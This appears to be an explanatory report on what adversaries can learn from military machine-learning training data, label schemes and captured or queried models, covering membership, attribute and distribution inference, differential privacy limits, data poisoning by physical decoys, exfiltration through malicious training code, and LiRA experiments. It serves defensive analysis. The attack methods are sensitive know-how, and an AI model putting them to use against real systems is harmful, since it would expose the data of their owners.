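# What adversaries learn from military AI training data and labelling schemes

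## Training data, labels and the people who might study them

Armed forces use machine-learning models to find and name things in sensor data, such as vehicles in drone video, ships in radar images and transmitters in recorded radio traffic. These models learn from examples rather than hand-written rules. Engineers collect the examples (the training data), people mark and name the objects in them, and a training program adjusts the model until its output matches their labels. The label scheme is the list of names, with its hierarchy and its rules for borderline cases. The annotation guidelines are the written instructions for the people doing the marking.

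Collecting and labelling training data leaves traces that outsiders can sometimes access. Somebody films the examples in a particular place, a contractor often labels them, and researchers may publish a paper on the result. Studying these traces may show outsiders what the finished system can recognise, what its owner cares about, or where it tends to fail. Brian Sadler, a senior scientist at the US Army Research Laboratory, warned in Breaking Defense's *Big Bad Data* (2018) that an opponent who knows what data a system learned from can find ways to "fake out" the system. He cited no case of this happening.

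### Building a recognition model

An imaginary army wants its reconnaissance drones to pick out six kinds of vehicle: cargo trucks, tanks, infantry fighting vehicles (armoured troop carriers with a gun turret), self-propelled howitzers, fuel trucks, and bridge-layers, which carry a folding bridge on a tank chassis. Real lists can be about this long. The drone images in *Federated Learning for Object Detection* (2026) come from a downloadable collection with seven military categories: artillery, missile, radar, multiple rocket launcher, soldier, tank and vehicle.

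The army starts by collecting examples. It flies drones over a training range from April to August, films its own vehicles and a few foreign ones, and adds clips that soldiers have posted online. Real teams use such clips too. The footage in *Self-Supervised Real-Time Tracking of Military Vehicles in Low-FPS UAV Footage* (2025) came from Telegram, X and YouTube. Each frame the army films itself carries metadata, such as coordinates, date, altitude and camera type.

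Whoever chooses the label scheme limits what the model can report. In *Self-Supervised Real-Time Tracking of Military Vehicles in Low-FPS UAV Footage*, air defence systems, artillery, tanks, infantry fighting vehicles and rocket launchers share one category, "heavily armored". A model trained on those labels may detect a rocket launcher well, but it can't report whether the vehicle is a rocket launcher or a tank.

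Annotation guidelines set the rules for labelling each object on the screen. For *A2A-UAV* (2026), a collection of air-to-air images of drones, labellers drew a tight box around only the visible part of each drone, including its propellers. The invented army also has its labellers mark a vehicle under a camouflage net only if its turret or tracks show. Training usually treats everything outside a box as background, so this army's model will tend to miss a vehicle that a net covers completely.

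Labellers then draw the boxes and reviewers correct them, but people disagree about what they see. For *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 experts, mostly from firms that build self-driving and driver-assistance systems, and sorted the labelling errors the experts described into 18 types. One interviewee described different people labelling the same object as a car, a truck or a van. Another pointed out that guidelines can't cover rare situations nobody has foreseen. The industry is civilian, but the invented army's labellers would have the same trouble with a tank chassis that carries a howitzer.

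*Hacking AI* (Lohn, 2020), a primer for policymakers, describes a model as a set of adjustable numbers, from a handful to hundreds of billions, which training tunes to match the data. Anyone who has these numbers, called weights, can run the model. Lohn stresses that training does not separate patterns the engineers want from patterns they would rather avoid. If nearly all the army's bridge-layers stood on the same concrete apron during filming, the model may respond partly to the concrete.

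Before fielding the model, the army scores it on a test set of images kept out of training. It films these in January on a second, snowy range to see how well the model performs in conditions absent from the training data. Then it copies the weights onto its drones, where the model is one component among several. Lohn notes that a deployed system may combine a number of models and sensors, and that a person may overrule the result. Labellers mark the footage that comes back from operations, and the army trains the model again. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with other US agencies and with partners in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. The guidance divides this cycle into six stages, from planning to monitoring, and lists risks to the data at every one.

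### Scores and the long tail

The invented army's records might look like this.

| Category | Training examples | Test examples | Average precision (AP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo truck | 19,000 | 1,900 | 88 |
| Tank | 9,000 | 900 | 84 |
| Infantry fighting vehicle | 7,000 | 700 | 71 |
| Self-propelled howitzer | 3,600 | 360 | 76 |
| Fuel truck | 1,250 | 136 | 58 |
| Bridge-layer | 150 | 4 | 42 |

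AP is a score from 0 to 100 for how completely and correctly a detector finds one category. Each box the model draws comes with a confidence figure. Testers sort the boxes for a category from most to least confident and work down the list, tracking precision, the share of boxes so far that are right, and recall, the share of the real vehicles found so far. A box counts as right if it overlaps the labeller's box enough, commonly when the shared area is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. *SFFR* (2025), a paper on detecting objects in aerial images, defines AP as the area under the curve of precision against recall for a single category. The average over all categories is the mean average precision, which here is 70.

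That mean hides the result in the bottom row. The test set has only four bridge-layers. Suppose the model's most confident box is right, the第二 is wrong, the third is right, and the rest are wrong. Precision is 1 when the model has found a quarter of the bridge-layers and 2/3 when it has found half, so the AP is ¼ × 1 + ¼ × ⅔, or about 0.42. If the sixth box had also been right, precision at that point would have been 3/6 and the AP about 0.54. Because one vehicle can change the AP this much, an AP based on so few examples is at best a rough guide to the model's performance.

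Categories with few examples make up the long tail of a dataset. They are hard to avoid because some types of vehicle are more common than others. VisDrone, the civilian dataset used in *DroneScan-YOLO* (2026), also has a long tail. It contains 471,266 labelled objects in ten categories from 14 Chinese cities. Cars dominate, and several categories of small object are scarce.

The number of training examples affects how well a model detects a class of object, but so does how easily the model confuses that class with others. The invented army's training data has half as many examples of howitzers as of infantry fighting vehicles, but its model detects howitzers better because it often confuses the fighting vehicles with tanks.

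### What can leak, and who might see it

Every step produces something that an observer could use.

| Step | What it leaves behind | Who might see it |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Raw images; place, date, altitude, sensor | Contractor's staff, intruders, readers of a paper about the dataset |
| Fixing the label scheme | Category names and hierarchy | Labellers, bidders, the public if a notice or paper prints them |
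| Writing guidelines | Rules for borderline cases, sample pictures | Labellers, intruders |
| Labelling | Counts per category, disagreements, corrections | The labelling firm's staff, intruders |
| Training | Weights, records of training runs | Intruders, insiders |
| Scoring | Test images, AP per category, lists of confusions | Readers of a paper, intruders |
| Deploying | Outputs, and a device with the weights inside | Users with query access, an enemy who captures the device |

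Records of labeller disagreement can be among the more useful items for an adversary, because they show which things trained people find hard to tell apart. Some projects set out to produce such a record. *Now you see it, Now you don't* (2025) compares two sets of damage labels for the same 15,814 buildings, one made from drone images and the other from satellite images by labellers who never saw the drone images.

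The public can learn a good deal about military training data without a leak. STORE, a military dataset from a European defence project, is not public, but *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) uses part of it and describes that part. The recordings come from a military site at Fontevraud-l'Abbaye in France and a test facility near Kongsberg in Norway. One portion shows snow, and the other shows milder weather with some rain. The selection has 5,414 labelled people and 5,269 labelled vehicles, though these counts may not match the whole dataset.

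Workers at a labelling contractor see the images and instructions directly. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) buys labelling through Sequoia, a contract with Enabled Intelligence worth up to $708 million over up to seven years. Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* (2025) describes the firm as five years old. The labels support Maven, a programme that applies computer vision to surveillance imagery. Workers may not know whom they are working for. The Intercept (2019) reported that in Maven's early days under the Pentagon, crowd workers on a commercial platform labelled images for it without knowing that the military was involved.

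Someone who breaks into a network might copy anything in the table, and the network need not be the army's own. Saeeda and colleagues describe how car makers and several tiers of suppliers pass labelled data to one another, each with its own tools and quality checks. A defence programme with the same structure would give an intruder more networks to try.

### Querying a model and holding it

A user with black-box access can only send inputs to a model and see its outputs, such as bounding boxes and confidence scores. An enemy who recovers a drone and reads its memory may obtain the model's weights, which gives them white-box access. With the weights, they can run the model unobserved on their own computers as often as they like, and calculate how a small change in an image would change the output. Strout (2019), in *The 3 major security threats to AI*, reported that Jason Matheny, a former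 director of the US intelligence community's research agency, advised guarding a trained model as strictly as the most highly classified data used to train it.

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a terminology from the US standards agency NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), instead reserves "white-box" for an attacker with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and calls everything between that and near-ignorance "gray-box". By this definition, the enemy who has the captured weights but not the footage from the range is a gray-box attacker. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the research organisation RAND, also treat access as a spectrum and think a real opponent will more likely fall somewhere in the middle.

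Black-box access is probably harder to get in war than the laboratory literature suggests. Anyone can query a commercial model online, but a soldier underneath the invented army's drone can see only what it does next, not which boxes appear on the operator's screen. A dishonest insider, or an ally who has bought the system, is better placed to test it with chosen images.

### Capability, priority and weakness

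Suppose a rival intelligence service obtains the army's table of counts and scores. Its analysts could try to infer what the drone can recognise. To conclude from the 3,600 labelled howitzers that the drone can spot howitzers, they would have to assume that this dataset produced the model now in service and not some trial version. They would also have to assume that training worked, that the battlefield looks enough like the range, and that the drone's small computer runs the same model as the one in the laboratory. The AP of 76 is decent evidence that training worked, but it doesn't indicate whether the army ever fielded the model.

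Old data can invalidate this chain of inference. The NSA advises operators to retrain models regularly because the inputs to a working system drift away from its training data. A two-year-old copy of the table may therefore describe a model that the army has since replaced, and the new model may split old categories or add others. A category's absence from the table is even weaker evidence. The table has no air defence vehicles, but the army might find those with a separate model that works on radar signals. Zhang and colleagues based their study on an imagined American system of this sort, which combines cameras, imaging radar and intercepted signals to reach one judgement.

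Analysts can make a similar mistake with published datasets. DSIAC, a US defence information centre, describes xView, a public satellite-image dataset with 60 categories and a million labelled objects, which the Pentagon's innovation unit and NGA produced. An analyst can fairly infer that those two bodies wanted researchers to work on such images, but not that any fielded system was trained on them.

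Priority is what the owner chose to label, and it concerns people's intentions more than the machine. Occasionally an official announces it. In the Defense Department's 2017 article *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*, Colonel Drew Cukor said the project's immediate focus was 38 classes of object that the department needed to detect, especially in the fight against the Islamic State. Usually the analysts have to guess. The invented army labelled bridge-layers even though they are rare, so perhaps its planners expect an enemy to cross a river.

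That guess assumes that a planner chose the category. The army may instead have borrowed the label scheme from an ally, or an engineer may have added the category because a bridge-layer happened to be on the range and there was footage of it. Counts are also a poor measure of priority. Cargo trucks have the highest count because they are common, and the category the dataset's owner most wants may well be the one with 150 examples.

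An army that expects its contractor to leak could also create a decoy by adding a category it has no interest in and paying for a few hundred labels to make it look real. The analysts would not be able to tell from the files alone that the category was a decoy.

Weakness covers what is missing, rare or confused. The table seems to offer many examples, such as the small number of bridge-layers, the low AP for fuel trucks and the fighting vehicles that the model misclassifies as tanks. If the analysts also had the guidelines, they would find the rule on nets. Each item supports a guess about where the drone fails, provided that the labellers followed the rules, the army hasn't noticed the problem and collected more examples, and no other sensor or human operator makes up for it. The bridge-layer score is also weak evidence because it is based on only four vehicles.

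An intruder who mistakes a test set for a training set can draw the opposite of the right conclusion. Someone who copies the January folder will find thousands of vehicles in snow and may conclude that the drone works well in winter, but the army filmed them for testing because its training data had no snow. This mistake would be easy to make. NSA tells developers to keep training and evaluation data separate, so the two folders need not look alike, and test sets can be large. DroneVehicle, a public vehicle collection that *SFFR* uses, reserves 8,980 of its 28,439 image pairs, almost a third, for testing.

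The winter folder also affects how to interpret the scores, because an AP of 58 for fuel trucks in snow may be a poor indication of how well a model would detect them in July.

### Reading data and altering it

Leakage means an outsider learns something about the data or the model, but the model works exactly as before. Data poisoning means somebody changes the data so that the model learns the wrong thing. An intruder who copies the bridge-layer images has caused a leak, while one who relabels them as cargo trucks has poisoned the dataset and might do so without understanding much else about it. Vassilev and colleagues place poisoning in the training stage, when an attacker inserts or modifies examples, and place attacks that infer facts about training data after deployment.

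An adversary can sometimes poison training data without breaking into a computer system. The US National Academies, in a study of AI testing for the Air Force, warn that camouflage, concealment and deception in the physical world can bias or poison training data and labels. If the rival parks inflatable tanks where the invented army's drones gather footage, and the labellers mark them as tanks, the rival has put false labels into the training data. Leakage could make such a deception easier to plan, because someone who has read the annotation guidelines knows how labellers will treat a doubtful object. But evidence that an opponent could corrupt a model does not show that the opponent could learn anything from it.

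### What evidence there is

The public evidence on leakage comes in several kinds. Mathematical theory describes what a trained model can reveal about its training examples. In laboratory experiments, researchers attack models whose training data they know, so they can check their guesses, but the data are mostly civilian. Anyone can read published datasets and procurement notices, while leaked documents and reporting on labelling firms reveal some of what was supposed to stay private. Captured weapons are closest to the case that worries armed forces, but they have the least public evidence. States rarely publish what they have learned from an opponent's AI, since doing so would show the opponent what to fix. Most of the available evidence therefore concerns what an observer could learn, and very little of it records what an intelligence service has learned.

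## What theory says a model reveals about its training data

Theorists use guessing games to study what someone who captures a model, such as the invented army's, could work out about its training data. *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022) collects these games from the research literature and gives them a common form. A referee draws some training data, trains a model on it and keeps one fact about the data secret. The adversary receives the model, sometimes with other information, and tries to guess the fact.

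An adversary can guess correctly without learning anything from the model. If 95% of the army's images show daylight, someone who has never seen the model can always answer "daylight" and be right for 95% of them. Salem and colleagues therefore score the adversary by its advantage, which is (success rate − baseline) ÷ (1 − baseline), where the baseline is the success rate without the model. An advantage of 0 means the model was no help, and 1 means the adversary is always right. In the daylight example, a success rate of 96% would give an advantage of 0.2.

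### Four guessing games

| Game | What the adversary has | What it must guess | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | The model and one example | Whether the example was in the training data | Correct guesses, against 50% for a coin flip |
| Attribute inference | The model and part of a record | The missing part | How much more often the guess is right for training records than for fresh ones |
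| Distribution inference | The model and two candidate descriptions of the data | Which description is true | Correct guesses, against 50% for a coin flip |
| Data reconstruction | The model and, in the strict form, every training example but one | The remaining example | How often the guess comes within a set distance of the real example |

In the membership game, the referee flips a coin to decide whether to show the adversary an image from the training data or a fresh one from the same source, and the adversary guesses which it is. A membership test has limited use in war because the adversary must already have the image. But a reliable test could help a rival find out whether the army has obtained a certain batch of the rival's own photographs.

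Average accuracy can hide a serious leak, because an attack that does no better than chance on most images may be very reliable on a few unusual ones. Researchers therefore often report two rates. The true positive rate is the share of training images that the adversary correctly calls members, and the false positive rate is the share of other images that it wrongly calls members. False positives matter a great deal when members are rare. If a rival tests 100,000 photographs, of which 100 were in the training data, a test that catches all 100 but has a false positive rate of 1% will also flag about 999 photographs that the army never used.

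Domingo-Ferrer (2025) argues in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* that unless the training data cover a whole population, their owner can plausibly deny that a particular record was used, since the model may have learned from a similar one. This denial seems especially plausible for military images, because one photograph of a tank on a range looks much like the next.

Attribute inference suits records with several fields. An intruder may know the frequency, pulse length and time of an intercepted transmission but not which transmitter sent it, and may use the model to guess the transmitter. If the guesses are just as good for transmissions outside the training data, the intruder has learned about transmitters in general but nothing specific to the army's records. Privacy researchers may not count that as a leak, but an intelligence service would still find it useful.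 Salem and colleagues reserve the term "model inversion" for the version of the game in which the record comes from the wider population, though other researchers also use it for attribute inference.

In the strict form of data reconstruction, the adversary knows every training example except one and tries to recover the missing one. No real enemy is likely to know so much, but a model that withstands this adversary will withstand weaker ones. In a looser form, the adversary knows none of the examples and tries to recover any of them. Domingo-Ferrer points out that finding a record with 64 or more bits of unpredictable content by trial and error is as hard as finding a random cryptographic key of that length. A drone image contains far more than 64 bits, so blind search won't work, and anyone who reconstructs one must be exploiting something the model memorised.

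### The limit that differential privacy sets

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect what a trained model reveals. The owner adds random noise during training, so the same data could produce many different models, some likelier than others. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, give the usual definition. Take any two datasets S and S′ that differ by one record, and any set E of possible models. Training satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if

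Pr[model trained on S is in E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[model trained on S′ is in E] + δ.

A small ε forces the two probabilities close together. The δ is an extra allowance, which the owner should keep extremely small.

A limit on membership inference follows directly. Let S contain the disputed image and S′ lack it, and let E be all the models that would lead the adversary to answer "member". The probability on the left is then the true positive rate and the one on the right is the false positive rate, so

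true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ.

With ε = 1, a false positive rate of 1% and a negligible δ, the true positive rate is at most 2.718 × 1%, or about 2.7%. Guessing that a random 1% of images are members would catch 1% of the real ones, so the model adds very little. With ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, so the formula gives 2,981% and sets no limit. Applying the same definition to the answer "not a member" gives a limit of about 99.97%, which is hardly better. But ε = 8 still offers some protection against an adversary who must avoid false positives, because at a false positive rate of one in 100,000 the true positive rate is at most 3%.

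Kulynych and colleagues prove that limits of the same form hold for attribute inference and reconstruction. In these limits, the adversary's chance of success without the model replaces the false positive rate. If an adversary had a 2% chance of naming the transmitter without the model, access to a model trained with ε = 1 would raise that chance to about 5.4% at most.

They also show that the privacy risk can be smaller than a large ε implies. The state-level data from the 2020 US census have an ε of 10.6. By a standard calculation, the release could raise an adversary's success rate at inferring a personal attribute by more than 99 percentage points. By their more exact method, the increase is at most 52 points, and less than 0.001 points for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

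A differential privacy guarantee depends on what counts as one record. Kulynych and colleagues say the guarantee should cover all the data about whatever the owner wants to protect, but the usual practice is to treat each record separately. The army's 150 bridge-layer images may show only five vehicles, with 30 frames of each. A guarantee of ε = 1 per image would then weaken to ε = 30 per vehicle, because removing a vehicle means removing 30 images and applying the definition once for each. At ε = 30, the probability of a given training result could change by a factor of up to e^30, which is more than ten trillion.

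### Guessing the make-up of a dataset

In distribution inference, which NIST calls property inference, the adversary tries to learn an overall fact about the training data. *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks* (Suri and Evans, 2021) defines this as a game with two versions of the same dataset. For example, 50% of an army's images might show desert in one version and 60% in the other. A referee picks a version at random, draws a training set from it and trains a model, and the adversary guesses which version was used. The adversary does not need the army's own images, but does need similar ones and a hypothesis worth testing.

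The adversary can also ask whether something appears in the data at all. *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (2025) treats this as a special case where one of the two shares is zero. *Distribution inference risks* (Hartmann, Meynent and colleagues, 2022) extends the game to an adversary who estimates a share directly, and to one who knows only what a particular party's data generally look like and asks whether that party contributed any. An analyst might use such games to find out whether the army has any images of snow, what share of its images came from one sensor, or whether an ally supplied some of them.

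If a model generates text or images, an adversary may be able to estimate the makeup of its training data by counting what the model produces. *QuanText* (2026) describes attackers who generate many samples and measure the share that have a given property, on the assumption that the output mirrors the training data.

Suri and Evans compare leaks by how many examples the adversary would have to draw from the training distribution to guess as accurately as the leak allows. Suppose the analyst sees 100 random images from the army's collection and must decide whether 50% or 60% of the collection shows desert. The best rule is to answer 60% if at least 56 of the images show desert, and 50% otherwise. This rule is right about 86% of the time when the true share is 50% and about 82% of the time when it is 60%, for an average of 84%. With ten images the average falls to 63%, and with 1,000 it rises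 to 99.9%. So a model that lets the analyst choose correctly 84% of the time has leaked as much about the desert share as 100 images would.

The formula that Suri and Evans give for such a choice produces a much smaller number. For an accuracy of ω and these two shares, it is

n = log(4ω(1 − ω)) ÷ log(0.5/0.6),

which comes to about 3.4 images when ω is 0.84. An analyst who really saw three or four images would be right only 57% or 58% of the time. The gap arises because they derived the formula from a generous upper limit on what n images could reveal. The result is therefore a minimum, and the real leak may be equivalent to many more images.

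When an adversary estimates the share directly, the measure of leakage is α(1 − α) ÷ ω, where α is the true share and ω is now the mean squared error of the estimates. This version matches ordinary random sampling exactly. If half the images show desert and the adversary's estimates are typically off by five percentage points (a mean squared error of 0.0025), the model has leaked the equivalent of 100 images.

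### Why protecting single records leaves proportions exposed

Differential privacy doesn't prevent distribution inference, and its designers never intended it to. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (De Cristofaro, 2020) describes the aim as learning nothing about an individual while learning useful information about a population. The share of desert images in a training set is information about the population. The guarantee covers a change of one image, but an army would have to replace 1,000 images to move a dataset of 10,000 from 50% desert to 60%.

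Salem and colleagues prove the point with a simple "model" that only counts. Suppose the army counts the desert images among its 10,000 and publishes the total after adding random noise. For ε = 0.5 and a δ of one in 100,000, a standard formula gives noise with a standard deviation of about ten images. That is enough to obscure whether any one image is in the count. But the published total will be near 5,000 if the share is 50% and near 6,000 if it is 60%, and the noise is too small to hide the difference. As the dataset grows, the noise stays the same size, so the share calculated from the total becomes more accurate.

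The proportions in a training set are harder to infer from a neural network than from a count, but Salem and colleagues cite experiments in which the risk of such inference remained high for networks trained with differential privacy. They also prove that a model can reveal nothing about these proportions and still reveal individual records.

Domingo-Ferrer argues that property inference poses no significant risk to privacy, because a general fact about a dataset can hardly expose a particular person in it. That may reassure a hospital, but an army is often more concerned about general facts than individual records. It may lose a lot if an enemy learns that most of the newest pictures in its training data come from the Arctic, or that a single type of sensor supplied nearly all of them, but probably loses little if the enemy learns that the data included one particular picture of a truck.

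Some definitions of privacy cover properties of a whole dataset. *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks* (2026) describes Pufferfish, a framework in which the owner specifies what to keep secret, and attribute privacy, which applies that framework to dataset-wide properties. But attribute privacy concerns the process that generates the data rather than the model's outputs, so it doesn't directly limit how accurately an adversary can guess those properties.

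### Where the leak comes from

Hartmann and colleagues trace distribution leakage to three sources. One is the relationship between inputs and labels, which the owner wants the model to learn. In their example, a shop uses a model to predict who will buy a surfboard. If the model associates June with high sales, the customers probably live in the northern hemisphere. A vehicle detector could reveal its training data in a similar way. If most of the blurred tracked vehicles in the army's desert footage were howitzers, the model will tend to label a blurred tracked vehicle on sand as a howitzer. A better model leaks more in this way because it has learned the relationship more exactly.

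A model can also reveal information about its training data when its form doesn't suit the data, which Hartmann and colleagues call a wrong inductive bias. For example, the model might be a straight line that must pass through the origin, while the data follow y = x + 1. If the training examples have x values of 1, 2 and 3, the best-fitting slope is 1.43. If the values are 2, 4 and 6, it is 1.21. The underlying relationship is the same in both cases, but anyone who sees the slope can tell which of the two sets the owner used.

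The remaining source is a shortage of data. Even when a model has the right form, chance variation in a small sample leaves it slightly wrong, and the likely size of the error depends on the examples in the sample. In a linear model, examples close together give a less reliable slope than examples far apart, so a badly wrong slope suggests closely bunched data. This leak shrinks as the dataset grows. The army's 150 bridge-layers may therefore leave more of a trace than its 19,000 cargo trucks, which should leave little.

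Collecting more data reduces the errors that come from small samples, but it also helps the model learn the relationship between inputs and labels, which can increase the overall leak. Hartmann and colleagues therefore advise owners to deal with the other sources before collecting more data. They prove only that each source can cause a leak in at least one simple model, and their proofs give no figure for how much a particular vehicle detector leaks.

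### What the outputs disclose without an attack

An adversary may not need to win any of these games to learn a model's categories. De Cristofaro notes that a classifier most commonly outputs a probability for each class. The invented army's model would give each vehicle six probabilities, one per category. Anyone who sees the full output learns that there are six categories and, if the probabilities come with names, what the categories are. Adding noise in training can't hide the list, because a drone that finds bridge-layers is of little use unless it sends the operator the word "bridge-layer" or some code for it.

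MITRE, a US research organisation, keeps a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. One entry, *Discover AI Model Ontology*, says an adversary may obtain the categories a model can output through repeated queries, from a configuration file or from documentation, and that knowing them helps the adversary understand how the owner uses the model. Someone who holds the weights can usually work out the number of categories from the size of the model's last layer, even if the names are missing. With query access alone, an adversary sees a category only after sending an input that triggers it, so rare categories may stay hidden.

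Another entry, MITRE's *Discover AI Model Outputs*, describes how scores not intended for the user may appear in logs or software responses. These scores can reveal more than the list of names alone. For example, if howitzers regularly score 0.5 as howitzers and 0.4 as tanks, the model has trouble telling the two apart.

The outputs still leave out the label scheme's rules for borderline cases and guidelines such as the army's instruction on camouflage nets. The system may also merge categories before it displays them, so that the operator sees "armoured vehicle" where the labellers chose between three types. A model that describes images in free text may have no fixed list of categories to reveal.

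### What the games leave out

The games measure what an adversary could achieve under stated conditions. They don't measure how likely anyone is to obtain the model or attack it. Salem and colleagues note that most games set no explicit limit on the adversary's resources, and many also give the adversary the distribution from which the owner drew the training data. A real enemy may have few images that resemble the army's. Domingo-Ferrer writes that most attacks seem less effective in the real world than the literature suggests.

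The referee's coin also makes both answers equally likely, but an analyst usually starts with an opinion. An analyst who is 90% sure that the desert share is 60% rather than 50% should still be about 63% sure of that after a test that is right 84% of the time points to 50%.

The games also don't measure how useful a correct guess is to the adversary. According to Salem and colleagues, the consequences of a successful attack depend on the adversary's goal and on the design of the system, including how sensitive its training data are. Knowing that 60% of the images show desert is very useful if the army chose them for a war it expects to fight, but of very little use if the army's only training range happens to be in a desert. The adversary's advantage in the game would be the same in both cases.

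## Experiments that recover facts about training data from models

Researchers have spent more than a decade testing how much trained models give away. An early overview for a security audience came from Sandia National Laboratories, which works for the US nuclear weapons agency. Kegelmeyer, Wendt and Safta (2019), in *An Overview of Training Data Security Vulnerabilities*, listed six ways for training data to escape:

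1. Malicious training code hides data in the model's parameters.
2. Malicious training code hides data in the labels that the model gives.
3. The model memorises a rare string by accident, and an outsider draws it out.
4. An outsider recovers part of a training record, or a typical image for a category.
5. An outsider confirms that a particular example was in the training data.
6. An outsider copies the model by querying it, then studies the copy.

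The list omits distribution inference, although Ateniese and colleagues had described it in 2013. The Sandia team offered "a distressingly shallow set of ideas" as remedies. These included learning about differential privacy, being wary of other people's code, revealing no more of a model's output than necessary, and inspecting finished models, though the team warned that few tools existed for such inspection. Kegelmeyer repeated the "distressingly shallow" phrase four years later in another talk, *Adversarial Machine Learning: Categories, Concepts, and Current Landscape* (2023).

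Hiding data in parameters or labels requires somebody to tamper with the training software. Suppose the invented army trains its model on a network with no outside connection, but uses a contractor's code. The code could encrypt some of the training data and store it in digits of the parameters that hardly affect the model's decisions. An enemy who captured a drone carrying the model and knew the scheme could then read the data. Malicious code could also add meaningless images to the training set, with labels that encode a secret picture as ones and zeros. The model learns those labels, so an accomplice with query access can retrieve the picture. Kegelmeyer and colleagues took both methods from a 2017 paper by Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov. The methods prove that a model can carry secrets out, but they don't show how much a model leaks when nobody has sabotaged it.

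### Testing for a particular example

Models tend to make more confident predictions on examples they trained on than on new ones. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, used this tendency to test whether a record was in a model's training data. The attacker trains several "shadow models" on similar data to imitate the target model. Because the attacker knows which records each shadow model trained on, they can label its outputs "in" or "out", train another model to tell the two apart, and apply that model to the target's outputs. The attacker only needs to query the target, but must see the probability it assigns to each category.

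Shokri and colleagues tested whether an attacker could tell if a given record was in a model's training data. They attacked models that Google's and Amazon's commercial services had trained on 10,000 retail records. The median accuracy was 94% against Google's models and 74% against Amazon's. Accuracy against Google's models was still 90% when the shadow models, which the attacker builds to imitate the target, were trained on artificial records.

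These figures are a poor guide to the risk in practice. *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) pointed out that such tests had high false positive rates that researchers had not reported. It also found that image classifiers respond to training images and new images in mostly the same way.

Researchers now usually measure leakage with the likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, which Carlini and colleagues published in 2022. LiRA accounts for some images being easier to classify than others. Any decent model will be confident about a tank in an open field, so high confidence in that image is weak evidence that the model trained on it. To test one photograph, the attacker trains many shadow models, half with the photograph and half without, and records how confident each is in the correct label. The attacker converts each confidence p to a score, log(p/(1 − p)), because these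 scores roughly follow a bell curve, and then checks which group the target model's score fits better.

For example, suppose the scores centre on 3 for shadow models trained on the photograph (a confidence of about 95%) and on 0 for those that were not (50%), with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. If the army's model gives a confidence of 90%, the score is about 2.2, which is about eight times as likely if the photograph was in the training data than if it was not. But an attacker who can tolerate only one false alarm in 1,000 would need a score of about 3.1, and so would not classify this photograph as training data.

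In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and two colleagues (2026) argue that earlier LiRA experiments chose easy targets because the models had overfitted, meaning they fitted their training examples much more closely than new ones. One standard target was 94% accurate on new images, but its average loss, a measure of error, was 71 times as high on new images as on training images. The researchers reduced this ratio to 1.9 with ordinary measures such as randomly rotating and recolouring the training images. They also tried starting from a model already trained on a large public collection. Both changes made the attack much weaker, and accuracy on new images rose to 94.1% and then 97%.

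Duong, Gomez-Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks for Privacy Measurement in Federated Learning*, ran LiRA on models that sort aerial images by type of scene. The table gives, for each of the two studies, the share of training images that LiRA found at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Random guessing would find 0.1% of them.

| Image collection | How the researchers trained the model | Training images found |
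|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: 60,000 small photographs, 10 categories | From scratch, as in the original LiRA experiments | 10.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | From scratch, with more measures against overfitting | 2.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | From a pre-trained model, with those measures | 0.5% |
| GTSRB: 51,839 traffic signs, 43 categories | From scratch | 0.3% |
| GTSRB | From a pre-trained model, with those measures | 0.1% |
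| AID: 10,000 aerial images, 30 categories | All the training data in one place | 7.1% |
| UC Merced: 2,100 aerial images, 21 categories | All the training data in one place | 8.7% |

Each model trained on only part of its collection, and the researchers used the rest to measure false positives. The UC Merced figure is rough because they had fewer than 1,500 other images to test, so a rate of 0.1% allows at most one false positive. At the same rate, simpler tests based only on the model's confidence found none of the UC Merced training images.

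LiRA becomes less reliable when the attacker can't check the results. In earlier experiments, researchers set the threshold for calling an image a member from the target model's scores on its own training data, which a real attacker doesn't have. Jebreel and Sánchez set it from the shadow models instead. On CIFAR-10, with measures against overfitting, they aimed for a false positive rate of 0.001% and got 0.033% on average. If one in ten candidate images had been in the training data, about 91% of the images LiRA flagged would be members. If only one in 100 had been, the figure would be 67%, and it varied widely between target models. Repeating the training with different random choices also changed which images LiRA flagged, although its ranking of images from most to least exposed was steadier.

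### Small private datasets

An army rarely has enough images to train a large model from scratch. It would more likely fine-tune a public model, which means training it further on the army's own images. The CIFAR-10 results suggest that fine-tuning reduces leakage, but the researchers had thousands of images for each category.

Bai, Pradhan and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning*, fine-tuned two public image models with varying numbers of examples per category and compared a range of attacks on them. LiRA was the strongest in most settings, and it did best when each category had few examples. Its success roughly followed a power law, in which each doubling of the examples per category cut the share of training examples it identified by about the same proportion. Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Dataset Properties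 on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, had derived this relationship for a simplified model. They estimated by extrapolation that protecting the most vulnerable examples by adding examples would take a very high number per category.

Fine-tuning only part of a model doesn't seem to protect the training data much. Bai and colleagues tried retraining just the last layer, adding small adjustable components throughout the network, and retraining everything. The strongest attacks worked about equally well in all three cases. They also found that LiRA gained little from more than 64 shadow models, and a well-funded opponent could easily train 64 for a small image model.

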